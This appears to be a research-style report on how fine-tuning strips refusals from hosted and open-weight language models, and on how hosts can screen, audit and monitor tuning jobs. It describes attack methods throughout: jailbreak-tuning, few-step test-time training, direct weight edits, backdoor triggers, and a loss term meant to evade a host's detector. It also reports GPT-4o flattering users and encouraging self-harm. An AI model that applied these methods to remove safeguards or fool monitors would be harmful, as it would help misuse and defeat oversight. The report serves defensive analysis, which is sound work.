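StrongREJECT measures whether a model is willing to answer and whether the answer looks useful. A tuned model that scores 0.9 has lost its refusals and gives specific, convincing-sounding answers. StrongREJECT improves on older tests that only counted refusals, because a model can agree to help and then produce rubbish. The score detects some of these cases. When Murphy and colleagues had models answer in cipher or in languages with little training data, refusals fell but the scores stayed fairly low, probably because the answers had got worse.

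Murphy and colleagues point out that the judge's score doesn't show whether an answer is correct or complete. A recipe with a fatal mistake in the third step may look as specific and convincing as one that works. Their interim report gives two examples of misleading scores. In the first, a tuned version of an open-weight DeepSeek model scored over 93% and refused only 1.7% of requests. When the researchers read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and that the quality had dropped badly, so they reported a lower-scoring version whose answers they had checked by hand. In the second, an automated jailbreak rewrote a harmful request into a nearly harmless one, and the judge still gave the reply a high score.

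The test also cannot show which tuned model would be most useful to a criminal if they all score near the top of the scale. A model's usefulness then depends on how much it knows and can do. The requests vary widely in difficulty. One category covers non-violent crimes such as fraud, vandalism and hacking, and writing a plausible scam email takes no rare expertise. Success on such requests is weak evidence that the same model could help someone through the difficult stages of making a biological weapon.

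*Jailbreak-Tuning* nevertheless opens by stating that models from all three companies will "fully comply" with requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The experiments measured compliance and provide good evidence of it, but they did not test whether following the answers would get anyone further than using a search engine, a textbook or an open-weight model. MMLU doesn't measure this either, because it covers ordinary academic subjects and includes no harmful tasks.

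Better evidence is hard to get because researchers can't carry out real attacks to see whether the advice works, and a public test with detailed questions and model answers about weapons could itself serve as a manual. Murphy and colleagues call for controlled tests of harmful ability and regard the problem as unsolved. Their own experiments covered only questions and answers, and they leave agents for later work. An attacker might prefer to have a tuned model act as an agent, for example by breaking into a computer network step by step.

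## How much does control over the training run add?

Ordinary fine-tuning APIs restrict the learning rate, training method and number of steps. They also don't give customers access to the loss function or the model's internal state, or let them edit the weights directly. These limits do little to protect the refusals in today's models, because an attacker with well-chosen training data can remove those refusals without the extra control. Some of the limits could matter much more if developers found safeguards that better withstood training.

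### Learning rate, passes and harmful data

An attacker who can't freely raise the learning rate or the number of passes through the data might do less damage. Murphy and colleagues tested the effect of these settings on two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Each training file had 5,000 examples, of which 100, 50, 25 or 10 were harmful. They trained the models at five learning rates and scored them after each of five passes. At each setting, they compared plain harmful examples with three kinds of jailbreak-tuning, each with its own cue.

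More harmful data, higher learning rates and more passes all seemed to make the models more harmful. The attacks all did little at the lowest settings and reached about the same maximum at the highest. The choice of attack mattered only in between, where two of the jailbreak cues did clearly more damage than the third cue or the plain examples. Attackers can therefore use better data to make up for a host's low limits on these settings. A host could set the limits low enough that every attack failed, but honest customers' training would then probably achieve little too.

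Diluting the harmful examples protects some models better than others. The largest share of harmful examples that consistently got past the hosts' screening was about 2%. Google did no screening, so Murphy and colleagues could compare a 2% file with an entirely harmful one on two of its models. Harmfulness scores were higher with the entirely harmful file, by around 50 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Flash but only 10 to 20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which already scored close to the maximum after training on the 2% file.

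With ordinary APIs, the provider also chooses the optimiser, the rule that turns the measured error into changes to the weights. Hossain and colleagues ran 70 trials of a LoRA attack on a Llama model with one fixed optimiser, then another 70 in which the search could also try two others. The wider choice did not produce a stronger attack, and the best scores stayed at around 0.63 out of 1. When they instead increased the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000, the best scores rose to about 0.7. Hosted customers usually can't change the optimiser, but they can add examples, which helped the attack more in this test.

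### Training methods

Someone with the weights can retrain all of them, while a host may offer only LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices. Tinker, the low-level training service, offers only LoRA because it lets several customers' jobs share a pool of machines, according to Thinking Machines.

Restricting an attacker to LoRA makes almost no difference. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models of up to about eight billion parameters in nine ways. They tried 40 combinations of settings for nearly every pairing of model and attack, and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, by no more than a tenth. On StrongREJECT, harmful training averaged 0.81 with LoRA and 0.82 with all the weights. The best form of jailbreak-tuning, which also used LoRA, averaged 0.84 and was the strongest attack on 14 of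 the 21 models.

Larger models were no safer after LoRA training on 64 harmful examples. Llama-3-70B scored 0.93 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, each slightly higher than the eight-billion-parameter model from the same family.

These scores probably overstate what a hosted customer could achieve with the same methods. TamperBench's jailbreak-tuning files contained only harmful examples, and a host that screens customers' training data would probably reject them. However, Murphy and colleagues reached similar scores on commercial services with files that were 98% harmless.

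A hosted customer would also have to pay to try different training settings. Murphy and colleagues paid an average of $50 a job, and at that rate 40 attempts would cost $2,000. Some searching is necessary because careless training can severely reduce a model's abilities. When Hossain and colleagues maximised harmfulness without regard to lost ability, training all the weights cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

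### The number of steps

Tinker lets customers stop training after an exact number of updates, so researchers can use it to find out how little training an attack needs. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) used it to imitate test-time training, in which a model makes a few updates before answering a question and discards them afterwards. The technique is meant to improve performance on tasks such as complex reasoning.

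For each of 50 harmful requests, Antonelli and colleagues trained the model on five other harmful requests, each paired with only the opening words of a compliant answer. They then sent it the original request ten times and counted the attack as successful if at least one reply was harmful. The table shows the share of requests for which the attack succeeded on Tinker and on the researchers' own machines. All the runs used LoRA.

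| Model | Where it ran | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Own machines | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama3 8B | Own machines | 0% | 96% | 98% | 94% |
| Qwen3 32B | Own machines | 0% | 8% | 78% | 60% |
| Llama3 70B | Own machines | 10% | 28% | 94% | 86% |
| Qwen3 8B | Tinker | No success | No success | 56% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Tinker | No success | No success | 86% | 100% |

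No attack on Tinker succeeded with fewer than five training steps. After ten steps, GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, gave a harmful answer to every request at least once in ten tries. The share of individual replies that were harmful was 26% after five steps and 81% after ten. The researchers estimate that such an attack costs less than two dollars.

Even this small amount of training produced far more harmful answers than prompting did. When the researchers put the same five examples into the conversation without training on them, the seven models they ran themselves gave a harmful answer to about 11% of requests on average. After five training steps, the average was about 95%.

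The five-step threshold on Tinker is not a safe guide for a host that wants to stop such attacks by capping the number of steps. The attack failed on Qwen3 8B with fewer than five steps on Tinker, but it usually succeeded after one step on the researchers' own machines. They had reused their local settings on Tinker without adjusting them, so better settings might have worked sooner there too. The larger models in the table needed more steps, but the researchers had adapted the settings from smaller models, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from size.

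More training steps did not always help the attacker. On Tinker, the success rate for Qwen3 8B fell from 56% after five steps to 2% after ten. Antonelli and colleagues don't explain the drop, but overtraining may be the cause. Some models in the study produced gibberish or just repeated the phrase they had learned, and the researchers counted such replies as failures.

A cap on training steps low enough to stop these attacks would make fine-tuning nearly useless to honest customers. At 16 examples per step, one pass through a file of 5,000 examples takes more than 300 steps. The models in the table are all open-weight, and attacks on closed-weight models might need more steps. But to stop attacks this short, a cap would still have to be far below the 500 steps that OpenAI allows on even the smallest files.

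### Safeguards designed to survive training

Fine-tuning removes ordinary refusal training so quickly that limits on the training run do little to preserve it. Researchers have tried to improve tamper resistance, the ability of safeguards in the weights to survive further training or editing. Some defences aim to make harmful training ineffective. Others aim to make it destroy the model's general ability, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

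Most of these defences only delay an attacker who keeps training. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six of them to four open-weight models and trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates. After three passes over the data, the model was more harmful than at release in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.37 on StrongREJECT's scale. At the highest learning rate, all six defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B ended within 0.013 of the undefended one. However, one defence kept harmfulness low throughout on the Zephyr model, and in some other runs harmfulness rose only as the model lost general ability.

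Three passes is far fewer than the 50 OpenAI allows, so a limit on passes would not stop this attack on a hosted service. The host would have to catch the 9,000 harmful examples when screening the data.

Hossain and colleagues found the same weakness with a wider range of attacks. Five of the 21 models in their main comparison had special defences, but at least one attack on every model scored above 0.74 while preserving most of the model's ability. TAR, a defence that trains a model against simulated attacks, lowered the worst score for one Llama model by 0.12. It also reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18% before any attack.

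### Access to weights and internal state

Someone who holds the weights can also remove refusals without any training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested a direct edit to the weights of Llama-3.1-8B. On three sets of harmful requests, the ordinary model answered between 5% and 13% before the edit and between 85% and 97% afterwards. The edit worked almost as well on a version with SEAM, a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. That version answered at most 2% of the requests before the edit and between 73% and 96% afterwards.

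Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as answered if any of them worked, which overstates how well a single version works. But an attacker who chose ten versions in advance, using a separate set of requests, would have done nearly as well against SEAM, with success rates between 70% and 96%. The edit did little damage to general ability. Applying one version to every question lowered the ordinary model's MMLU score from 68% to 67%.

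In a direct comparison on one of the three sets, editing also beat fine-tuning. Fine-tuning got harmful answers from the undefended model 77% of the time, and the edit got them 99% of the time. The difference was larger for a model with TAR, at 50% and 83%. Safeguards built to resist training may therefore fail against someone who can edit the weights, even if they slow down a customer fine-tuning a hosted model. Kuo and colleagues designed an additional defence against the edit, but combining it with TAR lowered the success rates only to 43% for fine-tuning and 67% for editing.

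Access to the model's internal state seems to add less. One attack in TamperBench changes the model's internal representation of a prompt, which an ordinary API does not allow, and leaves the weights unchanged. It did comparatively little damage to models with seven or eight billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues did not search for the attack's best settings, because each run required seven or eight times the resources of a fine-tuning run, so their results may understate its strength.

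An attacker who can fine-tune away a model's refusals has little need for these other routes. A customer using a hosted model therefore loses little by not having them, as long as ordinary fine-tuning still works.

### If tamper resistance improved

Limits on learning rate and steps could become important, because many defences protect a model only against a limited amount of change. Zloczower and colleagues describe one common type as training that tries to keep the following quantity low:

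max L(θ + δ), over all changes δ in the set Δ.

Here θ stands for the model's weights, L measures how far the model departs from safe and useful behaviour, and Δ is the set of changes the defence is designed to withstand. In some versions the changes apply to the model's internal state instead of its weights. Someone who has downloaded the model can keep training until the change falls outside Δ. A host can try to prevent this by capping the learning rate and the number of steps, which together limit how far the weights can move.

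TamperBench gives an idea of how much control over the training run could help. Hossain and colleagues limited a LoRA attack to 64 steps and 2% harmful data, and tuned a defence called Booster to resist it. They then searched again for the best attack within those limits. Booster reduced the score after the limited attack from 0.56 to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 for a Llama model. Without the limits, the attack scored at least 0.82 against every defended model in the test.

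The score of 0.07 is probably too optimistic for a real service. The limited attack did not use jailbreak-tuning, which in Murphy and colleagues' experiments had its greatest advantage over plain harmful data at intermediate settings. And a cap of 64 steps would rule out many legitimate jobs.

Limiting the number of training steps would also give incomplete protection if customers could still raise the learning rate. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, measured how much training it took to restore a Llama model's score on a test of hazardous biology after defences had lowered it. With one of these defences, TAR, 510 steps at the lowest learning rate raised the score from 29% to only 31%. At a rate 30 times higher, about 66 steps raised it to 62%.

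Control over the loss function might help an attacker avoid detection. Antonelli and colleagues propose that a host compare each tuned model with the original on a private set of harmful questions, and flag the job if compliant answers have become much more probable. On four small models, this test caught every attack and wrongly flagged at most 2% of harmless jobs. The researchers warn that an attacker could probably evade it by adding a loss term that penalizes the kind of change the host looks for. A customer of an ordinary API can't change the loss function, so they would have to get the same effect through their choice of training data.

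Direct editing would matter most if developers relied on defences that slow training down. Rosati and colleagues start from a standard result about how many steps, k, gradient descent (the basic method of training) may need:

k ≥ (L‖θ₀ − θ*‖)² / ε².

In this formula, L measures how sharply the loss curves, ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ is the distance from the starting weights to the ones the attacker wants, and ε is how close to a solution the training has to get. Doubling L makes the bound four times as large. The researchers' method, SpecDef, increases L without changing the model's answers. But they proved that an attacker who knows enough about a defence of this broad type can undo it by altering the model in a way that makes it larger. Only someone with the weights can do that, so SpecDef might hold on a hosted model even though it fails on a downloaded one. However, SpecDef slows all training, so a company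 that sells fine-tuning would also slow down its honest customers.

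## How much protection comes from the host's oversight?

Limits on the training run do little to protect a hosted model's refusals, so most of the remaining protection has to come from the host monitoring customers and stopping misuse. The table lists the host's chances to intervene in the order a fine-tuning job reaches them. For each, it shows how much protection the host gets once the model has stopped refusing, and what happens to that protection when the weights are public.

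| Host's chance to intervene | Once the model no longer refuses | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Check who the customer is | Still useful, because the host knows whom to ban | Anyone can download the model |
| Screen the training data | Too late for this job | Nobody screens it |
| Test the tuned model | Can reveal the missing refusals before the customer gets access | Nobody has to test it |
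| Filter prompts and answers | Still works, if the filter can recognise harmful text | Users can switch the filter off |
| Keep logs and ban accounts | Still works | The developer has no logs and no account to ban |
| Delete the tuned model | Still works, but the customer keeps any saved answers | Copies stay in circulation |

Filters remain in place after fine-tuning. They normally have to catch only the harmful answers that the model fails to refuse, but if the model has been tuned to comply with everything, they have to catch every harmful answer.

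### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

The publisher of an open-weight model can include a filter with it, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that anyone running the model can easily disable it. The publisher also can't check users' identities, watch for misuse or enforce a usage policy. Two of the paper's co-authors agree on this point despite having given policymakers quite different advice. Peter Henderson led the Stanford brief that played down the difference between open and closed models, and Elizabeth Seger led the 2023 paper arguing that some future models would be too dangerous to release.

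Two OpenAI releases show why it helps to be able to withdraw a model. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

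### What screening the data achieves

*Jailbreak-Tuning* gives a rough idea of what screening achieves by comparing two Gemini models. Fine-tuning on entirely harmful files weakened Gemini 1.5 Flash's safeguards far more than fine-tuning on files that were 2% harmful, but the difference was smaller for Gemini 2.0 Flash, where the entirely harmful files did only somewhat more damage.

Screening that forces an attacker to dilute the data would therefore have protected the older model considerably and the newer one very little. Murphy and colleagues suggest that 1.5 Flash learns harmful behaviour more slowly and so needs more harmful data. They recommend that hosts screen more strictly for models that are easier to corrupt. The comparison leaves out some of the benefits of real screening, since nobody rejected the researchers' files or investigated their account. Amazon's service did screen,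 and it blocked the jobs that would have trained Claude 3 Haiku on plain harmful data, so the researchers have no results for them.

Stricter screening of fine-tuning data soon produces false alarms. In Murphy and colleagues' tests on small open-weight models, ten harmful examples in a file of 5,000 could be enough to weaken safeguards. Suppose a filter caught all ten but also wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless examples, or about 50. A host that rejected every file containing a flagged example would then reject nearly every large file.

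Real filters can do worse than this. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran the training files from eight published attacks through OpenAI's moderation tool. It flagged nothing in most of them. One file was 99% ordinary examples from HelpSteer, a public Nvidia dataset, and 1% adversarial examples. The tool flags about 11% of HelpSteer, including a passage on why people fear death, but it flagged none of the adversarial examples.

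A better filter for harmful text would not solve the whole problem, because fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken refusals, as Li and colleagues confirmed in their own tests. A filter that checks examples one at a time would find nothing harmful in a file of such examples.

Screening that is too broad blocks honest customers. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025), posted on a Microsoft forum, describes an organisation that had permission to modify the content filters on its deployed models. Its training job still failed because Microsoft's checks found violent material, which Ayala said was essential for the classifier the organisation was building. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, customers on OpenAI's forum complained that the company had rejected clean files as unsafe without explaining why. Companies have some reason not to explain, since a detailed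 explanation would also help attackers.

### Testing the tuned model

Microsoft and OpenAI both test models after fine-tuning. These tests can catch damage that data screening misses, because they measure how the model behaves. If harmless data has accidentally weakened the model's refusals, its answers to a set of harmful questions may show it.

A tuned model may refuse ordinary test questions and comply only when a request takes a particular form. Egler and colleagues found that several of the models they attacked looked fairly safe on a standard test of 330 harmful requests but gave far more harmful answers when the researchers adapted the test to the attack. A fixed test is therefore much better at catching accidental damage to safeguards than at catching a customer who has planned around the test.

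These tests also produce false alarms. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a tuned version of GPT-4.1 mini had failed the company's checks, although an earlier version trained on the same data with the same settings had passed. OpenAI replied that it had released an update to stop this from happening again.

### Auditing the whole job

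An auditor who can see both the training data and the resulting model can use one to interpret the other. For example, if the data contains an odd recurring phrase, the auditor can try that phrase on the model. Egler and colleagues automated this with an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The agent could read the training file, have other models summarise it, question the model before and after tuning, run the standard harmfulness test or an adapted version of it, and write code. It then rated the fine-tuning job's risk from 0 to 10.

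The researchers tested the agent on models they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, eight with published attacks and five with harmless data. They audited each model 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows what percentage of audits raised an alarm on the attacked models, at three false-alarm rates on the harmless models.

| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
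|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmfulness test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, both models and an adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The agent had a detection rate of 56.2% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With all its tools, it caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time, although OpenAI's checks had let all of them through. It also often identified what an attack was meant to do.

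The false-alarm rate is very uncertain because it comes from only 100 audits, 20 for each of five harmless models. A rate of 1% therefore means one false alarm. With all the tools, allowing one false alarm instead of none raised the detection rate from 6.2% to 56.2%. Five models also can't represent the thousands of different harmless jobs a host would see.

Even if the rate is right, most alarms could be false. If 100 out of 100,000 jobs were malicious, the agent would catch about 56 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless jobs. The host could reasonably use such an alarm to decide which jobs a person should review, but not to ban customers automatically.

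The value of a 56% detection rate also depends on what the host does after catching an attacker. If the host only blocks the job, an attacker with three independent tries has about an 82% chance of getting at least one past the auditor. If the host closes the account and checks identities well enough to keep the attacker out, most attackers get only one try.

Some of the false alarms were partly justified. One model, trained on Kashmiri text for a harmless purpose, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very helpful or coherent. A host might want to know about such a model even if the customer meant no harm. It is hard to say what counts as a mistake because the researchers labelled jobs by the customer's purpose, while the agent judged the model's behaviour.

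A single agent had a detection rate of 5.6% with no false alarms. The rate rose to 49.4% when ten agents with the same tools audited each job and another agent reviewed their work and investigated further. A simple audit cost about $1 and took several minutes, while the fine-tuning jobs cost $120 on average, so repeated audits would add perhaps a tenth to the price of a typical job in the study. They would add proportionally more to the price of small jobs, such as the ten-example attacks that Yoon and colleagues ran for less than $2 each.

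A much stronger model than Claude Sonnet 4, which dates from 2025, would probably make a better auditor, but attackers can improve too. Egler and colleagues tried and failed to distract their own agent with misleading data, though they expect a sophisticated attacker might succeed. They also think the detection rate is still too low for production use.

### Auditing the change in the weights

A host also has the weights from before and after training, so it can examine exactly what a job changed. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, developed an audit that uses only this change. The auditor first trains copies of the same base model on purely harmful answers, on refusals and on ordinary tasks. The changes from these training runs serve as references. For a new job, the auditor finds the mixture of references that best fits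 the change in the weights, ΔW:

ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N

Here μ_C is the average change from training on harmful answers, and μ_N is the average change from the two harmless kinds of training, weighted equally. The nonnegative coefficients γ_C and γ_N measure how much the job resembles each. The job's score is γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N), so a higher score means the job more closely resembles harmful training.

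The method, called TRACE, worked well on four open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters. Bao and colleagues measured its accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen harmful job scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. This averaged between 91% and 100%, depending on the test, while guessing would give 50%. TRACE could also distinguish a model trained to answer harmful requests from one trained to refuse the same requests. That would help customers who have a good reason to include harmful requests in their training data.

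These results don't give a detection rate at a fixed rate of false alarms, which a host would need to choose a threshold. Bao and colleagues also found that the score follows the proportion of harmful examples in a file much more closely than their number. The smallest harmful share in their main experiment was 1%, and scores varied more at the low end. An attacker who dilutes the harmful data, as Murphy and colleagues did, may therefore do serious damage while raising the score only slightly.

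Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, instead got tuned models to describe what they had learned. They trained one LoRA add-on on hundreds of versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with a known planted behaviour, so that every version reported its behaviour. The host can then attach the add-on to a new tuned version of the same model, or remove it, but a customer of an ordinary API can't do either.

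The researchers tried this on nine models that they had covertly tuned to comply with harmful requests. The procedure identified the missing refusals in 57.8% of runs, and at least once in five runs for seven of the nine models. The add-on's training included no attacks of this kind, so the result is encouraging. But each run produced five guesses and counted as a success if any was right, so the 57.8% is not comparable with Egler and colleagues' 56.2%, which was measured under a limit on false alarms.

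Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, measured false alarms on a much larger set of harmless models. A language model read a one-page summary of how training had changed a very small model's weights, along with a description of the training's purpose. Some of the tuned models had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase switches on. Here, the phrase made the model write code that contacted the wrong server. The language model flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models and 7 of the 320 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 2.2%.

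With LoRA training, however, the reviewer caught none of the 48 models with the backdoor. It caught 41 of them when given a comparison of what the original and tuned models would write in six example tasks. LoRA doesn't hide every change from an audit of the weights, since TRACE worked on models trained that way. But Bulut's results suggest that a host should run the tuned model as well as inspect its weights.

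### Watching the model in use

Even if an attacker's fine-tuning job passes every earlier check, the resulting model still runs on the host's computers. Microsoft's *Default safety policies* describes filters that check both the customer's prompts and the model's answers, and block a request when either is too harmful. But customers can configure these filters, and some, such as Ayala's organisation, have permission to modify them. If a host relaxes the filters for a customer who can also fine-tune, it weakens the protection that matters most once fine-tuning has removed the model's refusals.

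Text filters can also miss disguised harmful answers, so some researchers monitor the model's internal state instead. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tested such a monitor on attacks that had already bypassed another system's safeguards. At one alarm setting, the monitor reduced the estimated share of attacks that succeeded without an alarm from 8.27% to 0.56%. But for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours in the test, at least one attack still succeeded undetected, and an attacker who keeps trying may need only one success.

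That result concerns jailbreaks. A customer's training could change the internal signals such a monitor uses, although the signal studied in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* persisted after harmful fine-tuning.

A host can also look for behaviour that the customer's training has added. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) used the difference between the original and tuned weights to find the main directions in which training had changed the model. They recorded how strongly ordinary requests activated each direction and flagged any request outside the usual range. Across nine sets of models with backdoors that switched off refusals, the method caught 93% to 100% of requests containing the secret trigger and falsely flagged fewer than 1% of harmless requests.

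Such a monitor could help against the strongest attacks in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, which also train the model to respond to a cue. But it has to learn what ordinary requests look like, and on a hosted service the attacker may send every request a tuned model receives, so the host would need to supply its own examples of normal use. The monitor may also have little to detect if the model complies with any harmful request without a cue. When Bao and colleagues adapted the underlying analysis of weights to audit harmful fine-tuning, its accuracy was only 57% to 66%, where guessing would score 50%.

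### Evidence of real misuse

There is clear evidence that people modify open-weight models for harmful purposes. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also cite research that found text models tuned specifically for malicious tasks, and report that people have tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

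*Jailbreak-Tuning* describes researchers' attacks on the fine-tuning services of OpenAI, Google and Amazon. These attacks show that a criminal could have done the same, but not how often criminals try. When OpenAI described in 2024 how it had disrupted state-backed hackers, it did not link them to fine-tuning.

Counting known cases of misuse would be a poor way to compare the risks of open-weight models and privately hosted ones. People often post modified open-weight models on public websites, where researchers can find and count them, but only the host and the customer can see a model tuned on a private service. Others can count misuse of that model only if the host recognises it and publishes what it found, so a short list of cases could mean that misuse is rare or that hosts are missing it.

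### The privacy cost

Better oversight usually means less privacy for customers, as Henderson and colleagues warned. OpenAI's *Model optimization* presents fine-tuning as a way to train on "proprietary or sensitive data" without including it in every request. A host's software would have to read this data, and a person may have to read it too if the software flags it.

Egler and colleagues' results suggest how much detection a host would lose by not reading customers' training data. When their agent could question the original and tuned models but couldn't read the training data, it caught only 1.4% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With the training data, it caught 20.3%. An audit like TRACE would be less intrusive because it needs only the weights, but it has so far been tested on straightforward harmful training, whereas Egler and colleagues chose attacks that are hard to see in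 the data.

Monitoring the finished model exposes the customer's prompts to the host. Customers who can't accept that can download an open-weight model and tune it on their own hardware. Stricter inspection may therefore drive some customers, both honest and dishonest, to models that nobody monitors.

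## Does a tuned closed model give an attacker more than an open-weight one?

Someone who wants a capable model without refusals can fine-tune a closed-weight model through its host, which may notice what they are doing, or download an open-weight model and strip its refusals in private. Hosted fine-tuning therefore adds to the danger only when the best closed model that customers can tune is more useful for the attacker's task than the best open-weight model, and by enough to justify dealing with the host.

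### The attacker's choice

An attacker can try both. If the host blocks a fine-tuning job, they can still download an open-weight model the same afternoon, so the failed attempt costs them some time and money and perhaps reveals who they are. Suppose the tuned closed model would be worth V_c to the attacker and the open-weight model V_o. Let p be the chance that the attacker gets what they need before the host intervenes, and K the cost of trying, including the risk that the host identifies them. If V_c is larger than V_o, trying the hosted model first improves on simply downloading the open one by

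p(V_c − V_o) − K.

If V_c is no larger than V_o, the attacker has no reason to use the hosted model, however poor the host's screening is.

When the closed model is better, how much of that advantage an attacker gets depends on the host's oversight. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent missed about 44% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If every alarm stopped an attack, p would be about 0.44 for a single attempt, and the attacker could expect less than half of that advantage before subtracting K. But OpenAI's own checks let all of those attacks through, so p on a real service may be much higher.

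Both values depend on the task. A better model adds almost nothing when writing scam emails, but a few months of AI progress could greatly help someone looking for unknown flaws in software.

### Why capability matters once refusals are gone

A model that declines to answer is of little use to an attacker, however much it knows. Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI measured how much models differ once they stop declining. Their toolkit, released in July 2025, estimates a model's "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying two numbers:

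share of dangerous requests answered × accuracy on a test of related knowledge.

The knowledge test uses harmless multiple-choice questions as a proxy for knowledge of weapons and hacking. The "safety gap" in the toolkit's name is the change in a single model's score on this test when someone removes its safeguards, not a comparison of open models with closed ones.

On the biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to about 85% for a 405-billion-parameter one. Most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, so they scored below 0.05 whatever their size. With their safeguards removed, models answered up to 95% of them. At that rate, the smallest model would score about 0.52 and the largest about 0.81.

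Those scores understate the difference in knowledge, because each question has four options and guessing alone would earn 25%. The smallest model scored 30 percentage points above that level and the largest scored 60 above it. But Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the method may exaggerate the danger if models answer dangerous questions less well than harmless ones.

Their results also suggest that an attacker may preserve more of a model's ability by working on downloaded weights. Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of the Llama models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Editing the weights directly to remove refusals barely affected quality, but only someone who holds the weights can do that. Fine-tuning doesn't always reduce ability, since three of the four OpenAI models that Murphy and colleagues checked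 did about as well on a general exam after tuning as before.

Closed models also face threats from weight changes if customers can fine-tune them. Dombrowski and colleagues overlooked this when they wrote that such threats "apply exclusively to open-weight models". At about the same time, other researchers at FAR.AI were using hosted fine-tuning to strip refusals from closed models.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of an open-weight model

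Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero while preserving its general ability. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in cybersecurity, on 264 puzzles from hacking contests.

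For biology, OpenAI mainly compared the tuned gpt-oss with o3, one of its leading closed models, using an internal version that doesn't refuse requests. On four in-house tests, the tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On another four tests, which OpenAI ran with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the two models did about equally well on average. On those four tests, the tuned gpt-oss scored roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight Chinese model that also had a browser.

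In cybersecurity, gpt-oss scored below o3 on every test where their scores differed, and the extra training barely helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as mishandling tools or stopping too early. No model, including o3, completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI concluded in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that even the tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

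Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open-weight models the same harmful training, so they may have underestimated what those models could do. An attacker in mid-2025 who chose the best open-weight model and trained it well might have done better than the published scores suggest.

The comparison with o3 is weak evidence about hosted fine-tuning, because OpenAI let customers tune the smaller o4-mini but not o3. Wallace and colleagues also trained away o4-mini's refusals, to test whether gpt-oss was weaker because they had given it only about half as much biology text in its original training. The two models were about equally good on general tests and on biology.

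That side experiment comes close to testing the attacker's choice directly. OpenAI trained two models to stop refusing, a closed one that customers could tune and an open-weight one, and neither had a clear advantage. But OpenAI did the training in-house, so the experiment doesn't show whether its fine-tuning service would have accepted such a job.

Some attackers don't need to tune a model. The public version of o3 refused only 0.7% of the time in the cybersecurity tests. Removing refusals helps an attacker only with requests that a better, untuned model would refuse. Real attacks might well trigger more refusals than the contest puzzles used in those tests.

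### Which closed models customers can tune

Most companies have kept their strongest closed models off their fine-tuning services. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, compiled a table in November 2025 of what each company offered:

| Company | Leading model in the table | Closed models that customers could tune |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon |
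| OpenAI | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini |
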